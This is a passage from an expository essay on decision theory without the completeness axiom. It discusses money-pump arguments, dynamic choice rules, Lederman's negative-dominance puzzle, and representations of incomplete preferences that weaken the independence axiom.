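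Thornley shows that this is true in general if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work out what she would choose later. Suppose she prefers B to C, but the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, an option she turned down earlier, and leaves only C. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would then have foreseen that every option ahead of her was worse than A, and she would have taken A.

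Without foresight, she can run out of permitted options. This happens if someone unexpectedly takes away her $40 and she has to choose between the $95 ticket and $10, because both are worse than the ticket she gave up.

Sami Petersen has stated a more general rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, which applies to whole plans. A plan is permissible at a given point if it meets two conditions:

- No plan still open to her is strictly better.
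- No plan that was open to her earlier was strictly better.

(A further clause excludes any plan that she finds exactly as good as an excluded one. It matters only if her preferences are not transitive, which Petersen does not require. He assumes only that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one.)

Petersen proves that if she knows what choices lie ahead, she can reach every outcome that was undominated at the start, and no others. She therefore neither accepts a certain loss nor passes up a certain gain. In the first example, she may keep the $100 ticket, or take the $40 and keep it. With the two bets, she may buy either ticket or both, but if she turns down the rain ticket, she must buy the other one.

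He extends the result to cases where chance events occur between her choices. His proofs for these cases assume a single probability measure, so they cover unsettled tastes but not the unsettled beliefs in Bewley's theory.

### A money pump that forces the loss

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson rejects this appeal to past choices. He argues that once the person has the $40, she can no longer get the $100 ticket, and having given it up is a sunk cost. Her choice should depend only on the options she still has, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. She does not prefer $40 to the $95 ticket, so taking that ticket cannot be irrational. If making both swaps is irrational, the mistake must be the first swap. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what she does later, so the first swap is a mistake even if she then keeps the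 $40.

This leads to a principle of precaution: one should not give up an option if doing so might lead to something worse and cannot lead to anything better. The principle protects her from the original pair of swaps, but Gustafsson shows that it exposes her to a different series of offers. In a version with the ticket, she starts with the $100 ticket and is offered each of the following in exchange for it, in this order, until she accepts one.

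1. A ticket with an even chance of $95
2. A ticket with an even chance of $90
3. A sure $40
4. A sure $39

She could refuse all four offers and keep her $100 ticket, but suppose she reasons backwards from the last offer. She cannot rank $39 against the ticket, so she might accept the $39. If she refused the third offer, of $40, she could end up with $39 and could not end up with anything she prefers to $40, so she would accept it. The second offer is then a choice between the $90 ticket and $40. She cannot rank these, so she might take the $90 ticket. If she refused the first offer, she could end up with the $90 ticket and could not end up with anything she prefers to the $95 ticket. By the principle of precaution, she must swap her $100 ticket for the $95 one.

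A loss was only permissible in the first money pump, but here it is unavoidable for anyone who has these gaps in her preferences and accepts Gustafsson's principles. He concludes that the gaps are irrational, but the principles seem more doubtful than the gaps, because they require her to accept a worse ticket to guard against later choices that she will fully control. She refuses all four offers if she follows inertia, and keeps the ticket or takes the $40 if she follows Thornley's policy.

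The comparison with sunk costs is also weaker than it looks. Considering a sunk cost is a mistake when it leads you to give up something you prefer. But she prefers neither the $40 ticket nor the $95 ticket to the other, so she can choose between them based on the past without giving up anything she prefers. Gustafsson notes that his argument would fail if a person who expects to follow a tie-breaking rule were then rationally required to follow it. He rules this out by assuming separability, so his case for completeness depends on that assumption.

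### Does the policy complete her preferences?

Critics object that rules like Petersen's complete a person's preferences over time. After giving up the $100 ticket for $40, she will always choose the $40 over the $95 ticket, just as she would if she preferred the $40. After enough choices, she might behave exactly like someone with a fixed a.

This is partly true. At first, she could not rank $40 against an even chance of any prize between $80 and $160. After she turns down the $100 ticket, Thornley's policy settles the choice for every prize below $100 but leaves it open for prizes from $100 to $160.

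Suppose further offers then come as a surprise, and she treats each one as the last. She may swap the $40 back for the $100 ticket and then refuse $41 for it. She has lost nothing, and her choices still show that her preferences are incomplete by the small-improvement test, because she has traded in both directions but an extra $1 does not persuade her to give up the ticket. The policy will make her behave as if her preferences were complete only if, for every pair she cannot rank, she has turned down something better than one of the two options.

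Petersen proves that his rule never closes a choice that was open at the start if no new options appear. He also shows that some choices remain open when new options appear, but this result assumes that comparability is transitive. That assumption fails for the person with the ticket, who can compare $40 with $10, and $10 with the ticket, but not $40 with the ticket.

### A constraint on choice, not on preference

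Gaps in a person's preferences do no harm if she follows one utility function, but the same gaps can leave her worse off if she draws a new one for every decision. Completeness would not protect her if her tastes kept changing. Someone who can rank everything at any given moment, but whose a varies at random between decisions, also ends up with the $95 ticket 20 percent of the time. The threat of loss is therefore a reason to coordinate one's choices over time, not to form a preference between the ticket and $40.

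It does give her a practical reason to act on a single utility function, since she then doesn't have to remember past offers or plan for future ones. But any value of a from 0.5 to 1 would protect her from the two swaps equally well, so the threat of loss gives her no reason to adopt one of these values over another.

Anyone who gives up completeness needs a different defence of the other axioms because, as Thornley points out, Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson's *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues that the money pump for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete, although it still works if they are merely indeterminate. If someone prefers A to B and B to C but cannot compare A with C, her preferences don't require her to swap A for C, so she need not complete the cycle of trades.

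## Is the independence axiom still reasonable without completeness?

Nearly all the theories compared so far rely on independence, so the axiom needs a defence that does not depend on money pumps. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) argues that independence has a surprising consequence for people with incomplete preferences.

### A better gamble with no better prize

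Lederman's *Of marbles and matchsticks* (2023) describes a collector who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She values each in proportion to how many she has and is risk-neutral, but she has no settled rate of exchange between marbles and matchsticks. In a simple version, she has two utility functions, one that counts marbles and one that counts matchsticks.

Suppose she can have one marble and one matchstick, or toss a coin for either three marbles or three matchsticks. One of each has utilities of (1, 1), and the two prizes have utilities of (3, 0) and (0, 3). The toss averages (1.5, 1.5), so in the theory of Dubra and colleagues she prefers it to one of each. But she prefers neither three marbles nor three matchsticks to one of each, so however the coin lands, she will not prefer what she gets to what she turned down.

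This violates a principle that Lederman calls negative dominance: a person who prefers lottery p to lottery q must prefer some possible prize of p to some possible prize of q. The argument for the principle is that someone who does not care about gambling for its own sake can have no reason to prefer a gamble except that she prefers one of its prizes.

Complete preferences never conflict with the principle. If someone with complete preferences does not prefer any prize of p to any prize of q, then she finds every prize of q at least as good as every prize of p, so no sensible theory would have her prefer p. The collector's case is different because, without completeness, not preferring one prize to another does not imply that the second is at least as good.

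The person with the unsettled a does not violate the principle either, because her prizes are sums of money, which she can rank. People with Bewley preferences do not violate it because they can rank all lotteries. The conflict arises only when someone cannot rank the prizes themselves. Klaus, for example, may prefer choosing at random between the two specialist restaurants to booking the third, although he prefers neither specialist to the third.

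A stronger principle, which Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti studied in 2008, does affect the person with the unsettled a. If she can rank neither p₁ against q₁ nor p₂ against q₂, it forbids her to rank a mixture of p₁ and p₂ against a mixture of q₁ and q₂ in the same proportions. She cannot rank $36 against the even-chance ticket, or a 51 percent ticket against $35, so the principle forbids her to prefer a coin toss between $36 and the 51 percent ticket to a coin toss between $35 and the even-chance ticket, although the first toss is plainly better. Lederman rejects the stronger principle for this kind of reason. Negative dominance allows the preference, because she prefers $36 to $35.

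### What exactly conflicts

Lederman proves that the following assumptions about the collector's preferences over lotteries are inconsistent, given that weak preference is reflexive and transitive:

- She prefers more of either good if she has no less of the other.
- If the prizes of a lottery differ in only one good, she finds the lottery exactly as good as its average prize.
- Her preferences satisfy independence.
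- Her preferences satisfy negative dominance.
- For some positive numbers a and b, she cannot rank what she has against gaining a marbles and losing b/2 matchsticks, or against gaining b matchsticks and losing a/2 marbles.

The proof needs only a few coin tosses. Let a and b both be 4.

1. A coin toss to gain or lose four marbles is exactly as good to her as no change, and so is a coin toss to gain or lose four matchsticks. By independence, an equal chance of each of the four results is also as good as no change.
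2. Now improve two of the results. If she loses four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks, and if she loses four matchsticks, she also gains four marbles. She prefers this improved lottery to no change.
3. Two of the four results now include a gain of four matchsticks, together with either no change in marbles or a loss of four. On average she loses two marbles. The other two results include a gain of four marbles and an average loss of two matchsticks. By independence, the improved lottery is as good as a coin toss between these two average trades.
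4. She therefore prefers the coin toss to no change, although she does not prefer either trade to no change.

The collector may still accept some trades, such as giving up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. Lederman also proves versions of the result for a collector who values each extra marble less than the one before, or who is averse to risk.

Independence and negative dominance are compatible if she is undecided enough. Suppose her set contains every utility function that never falls when she gets more of either good. One of these functions assigns 1 to any bundle with at least one of each good, and 0 to every other bundle. It ranks one of each above the toss for three marbles or three matchsticks, so she no longer prefers the toss. But she also cannot rank a single marble against an even chance of a hundred marbles or none, which is a serious drawback of satisfying negative dominance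 this way.

### Is a better average a good enough reason?

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, give a counterexample to negative dominance. Someone with a job offer can choose between two contracts. The first pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The second pays either $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, depending on a coin toss. The second contract averages $150,000 and 30 days, so if she values both money and holiday linearly, the first is better in both respects. She can sensibly prefer the first even if she cannot rank it against either possible result of the toss.

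On this account, her reason for the preference is that she expects more of each thing she cares about. Francis and Gustafsson accuse negative dominance of an "overall-ranking fetish", because it lets her consider only whether one prize is better than another overall, and not the money and holiday that make it better. (Gustafsson doubts that gaps in preferences are rational at all, so this is a defence of how people who have them should choose.)

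Lederman makes the opposite accusation, that a person who satisfies independence has to care about "global features" of a gamble, beyond how good its prizes are. This seems less damaging, because the collector doesn't value an average number of marbles in addition to the marbles themselves. She also has a second reason to prefer the toss. As in the earlier example with three options and a coin toss, whatever exchange rate she settled on, she would prefer one of the prizes to one of each, although the rate determines which prize.

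Lederman considers a similar defence for people who think that one option is always better but that it may be indeterminate which. This defence would not satisfy someone who thinks there may be no fact about which is better. Francis and Gustafsson's reply does not depend on which view is correct.

The preference for the toss is still odd, because once the coin has landed, the collector can swap her three marbles for one of each without acting against any preference. She then holds the option she had ranked below the toss. She benefits from the toss only if she keeps what she wins, so she needs a policy like those in the last section.

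Lederman also shows that someone can keep negative dominance and give up independence. In this alternative theory, a person finds a lottery as good as its average prize only if she can rank all its prizes against each other. The collector would then rather take an even chance of gaining four of each good or losing two of each than keep what she has. She has no such preference for an even chance of gaining four marbles and losing two matchsticks or losing two marbles and gaining four matchsticks, although the average is the same. The theory is consistent and respects stochastic dominance, but Lederman has found no utility formula for it and no good explanation of why independence should fail where it does. For now, independence looks like the better choice.

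In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) show that, given incomparability, negative dominance also conflicts with the principle that one lottery is better than another if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. They use this conflict to argue against incomparability itself. In the paper about the collector, Lederman treats the puzzle as only weak evidence for completeness, because complications in how gambles compare may be poor evidence about how their prizes compare.

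### What independence implies on its own

Another way to judge the axiom is to see how much of expected utility theory depends on it. Hara and colleagues start with reflexivity and independence alone, so preferences may be incomplete, intransitive and discontinuous. They prove that a preference satisfies these two axioms if and only if there is a collection of convex sets of utility functions, which they call coalitions, such that

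p ≽ q exactly when every coalition contains a function u with E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u).

In other words, a person finds p at least as good as q unless some coalition unanimously ranks q strictly higher.

If there are finitely many prizes, the coalitions are easy to construct. Each pair of lotteries where the decision maker does not find p at least as good as q gets a coalition, made up of all utility functions that rank q strictly above p. This coalition blocks p ≽ q. It would also block one of her actual preferences, p′ ≽ q′, only if p′ − q′ were a positive multiple of p − q. Independence rules this out, because p′ ≽ q′ would then imply p ≽ q.

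Each further axiom restricts the coalitions. (The results with continuity assume a compact set of prizes.)

| Axioms added | What the coalitions look like |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two coalitions share a member |
| Continuity | Each coalition is compact, and so is the collection |
| Continuity and transitivity | Each coalition has one member, as in Dubra and colleagues' theorem |
| Continuity, completeness and no cycles of strict preference | Some member belongs to every coalition |
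| Continuity, completeness and transitive strict preference | There is only one coalition |
| Continuity, completeness and transitivity | There is one coalition with one member, as in the standard theorem |

Three functions, with a equal to 0.5, 0.75 and 1, illustrate the differences. They value the ticket at $25, $39.70 and $50. If each function forms its own coalition, the person can rank two options only when all three functions rank them the same way, so she cannot rank the ticket against $35. If every pair forms a coalition, she follows the ranking given by most of the functions and prefers the ticket to $35. She can then rank everything, but for some lotteries her preferences form a cycle. If all three form a single coalition, she finds an option at least as good as another whenever any one function ranks it at least as high, so she is indifferent between the ticket and $35. She is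 also indifferent between the ticket and $36, although she prefers $36 to $35.

If preferences are complete and continuous and contain no cycles of strict preference, the representation has a function that belongs to every coalition. An option that maximises this function on a menu is at least as good as everything else there, because the functions in a coalition cannot all rank another option above it. For the same reason, a game between people with such preferences has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Other familiar results fail without full transitivity. For example, Hara and colleagues show that a risk-averse person with such preferences prefers to diversify between two assets, but not necessarily among three.

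Independence is therefore the axiom that lets us represent these preferences with expected utilities. The other axioms determine how many utility functions there are and how they combine. This helps explain why theorists gave up completeness first, but it does not show that people ought to satisfy independence.

### Theories with a weaker independence axiom

A few theories drop completeness and also weaken independence, mostly for reasons unrelated to negative dominance. Several of them allow for the attitudes to risk that Maurice Allais described in 1953, which violate independence even when preferences are complete. As Lederman points out, such theories do not solve the collector's problem, because they allow people to violate independence but do not require them to. The collector is neutral about risk and therefore still satisfies the axiom.

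Fabio Maccheroni's 2004 theory replaces the set U with a set of probability distortions. According to the summary in *Incomplete Variational Preferences* (Chambers, Melkonyan and Quiggin, 2017), a person prefers one prospect to another if the first has a higher expected value under every distortion in the set. Independence has to hold only for prospects that rise and fall together, so that none of them offsets another.

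Suppose a person values money linearly but treats a chance p of winning as if it were p^b, and considers any b from 1 to 2 sensible. The even-chance ticket is then worth between $25 and $50, the same range as with the unsettled a. If we add $900 to both of the ticket's outcomes to represent greater wealth, the range becomes $925 to $950, which is just as wide. With the utilities x^a, it would shrink to between $949.34 and $950. Maccheroni's theory can therefore describe someone who remains undecided about moderate risks even when she is rich.

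Her preferences violate independence because she cannot rank the ticket against $26, but she can rank them when each is combined with an even chance of $100. If she gets the ticket whenever she doesn't win the $100, she has a 75 percent chance of $100 overall, worth between $56.25 and $75. If she gets the $26 instead, the prospect is worth between $44.50 and $63. The ranges overlap, but the prospect with the ticket is worth more at every b, so she prefers it.

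Edi Karni and Nan Zhou instead replace U with a set of pairs, each made up of a utility function u and a weight function w. Each pair values a lottery p at

Σ p(x)w(x)u(x) / Σ p(x)w(x).

The weights represent how much attention each prize gets, apart from its probability. If u is linear in money and losing gets between one and three times the weight of winning, the ticket is again worth between $25 and $50. The theory replaces independence with a weaker substitution axiom. If p and q are equally good, one can replace p with q in a mixture and get an equally good mixture, but one may have to change the proportions. Chambers and colleagues explain that the theory separates two sources of indecision, unsettled tastes and unsettled perception. In the ticket example, one cannot tell from the range of equivalent sums alone which of the two is responsible.

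Hill weakens independence because preferences may reasonably be incomplete when the stakes are high, even if they are complete when the stakes are low. Suppose someone has seen fifteen draws from an urn of black and white balls, and nine were black. She can bet on the next draw, winning $15 if the ball is black and losing $10 if it is white. If she values money linearly, the bet is worth taking when the chance of black is above 0.4, and the evidence may be good enough for her to take it. If the bet is instead to win $1.5 million or lose $1 million, she may reasonably be undecided, but independence requires her to treat the two bets alike.

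Hill's theory replaces Bewley's set Π of probability measures with a nested family of such sets. A choice with higher stakes requires more confidence, so the person uses a larger set. For example, she might put the chance of rain between 0.45 and 0.55 when $1 is at stake, and between 0.4 and 0.6 when $100 is at stake. She then prefers a ticket that pays $1 if it rains to a sure 42 cents, but cannot rank a ticket that pays $100 if it rains against a sure $42.

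Hill notes that independence combines two requirements. If a person can rank two options, she must be able to rank their mixtures with a third, and the two rankings must agree. Hill's theory requires only that the rankings agree when she can make both. It weakens transitivity in a similar way. Someone might be willing to add one more small bet on the urn however many she already has, and still be unable to rank a hundred thousand of these bets against none. These departures can create gaps in her preferences but not cycles. If her preferences are complete, the theory reduces to standard expected utility.

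Splitting the axiom this way suggests how someone could resist Lederman's proof. If independence required rankings to agree only when they exist, the collector could decline to rank the first step's four-way lottery against no change. Hill's own theory does not apply to her, because it assumes that people can rank all lotteries with known probabilities and have doubts only about their beliefs.

Chambers and colleagues describe preferences by two amounts of money for each pair of acts f and g, rather than by sets of utilities or probabilities. The first, t(f, g), is the most one could subtract from every payout of f and still have f be at least as good as g. The second, b(f, g), is the most one could add to every payout of f and still have g be at least as good as f. Either amount can be negative. A person can rank f against g exactly when at least one of the two amounts is zero or more, and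 her preferences are complete exactly when the two amounts add up to zero for every pair of acts.

The person who values money linearly and puts the chance of rain between 0.4 and 0.6 cannot rank the rain ticket f against a sure $45, g, because t and b are both negative. Here t is −$5, because the ticket would have to pay $5 more in every state to be at least as good as the money when the chance of rain is 0.4. And b is −$15, because the ticket would have to pay $15 less in every state for the money to be at least as good when the chance is 0.6. If g is $35 instead, t is $5 and b is −$25, so she prefers the ticket. In both cases t and b sum to −$20, which matches in size the $20 width of the range of the ticket's expected value, from $40 to $60.

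The representation requires only reflexivity, transitivity, continuity and a preference for more money. An experimenter can therefore measure gaps in preferences by asking about prices, without first assuming that the subject satisfies independence. But because the representation is so general, the two sums do not separate beliefs from tastes, and answers about a limited number of acts can never refute the axioms. Chambers and colleagues therefore work out how weaker forms of independence restrict the two sums. One of these, radial invariance, requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when all their payouts shrink in the same proportion. With linear utility, Hill's bettor violates radial invariance, because she takes a bet that wins $15 or loses $10 but is undecided about the same bet with stakes 100,000 times as large.
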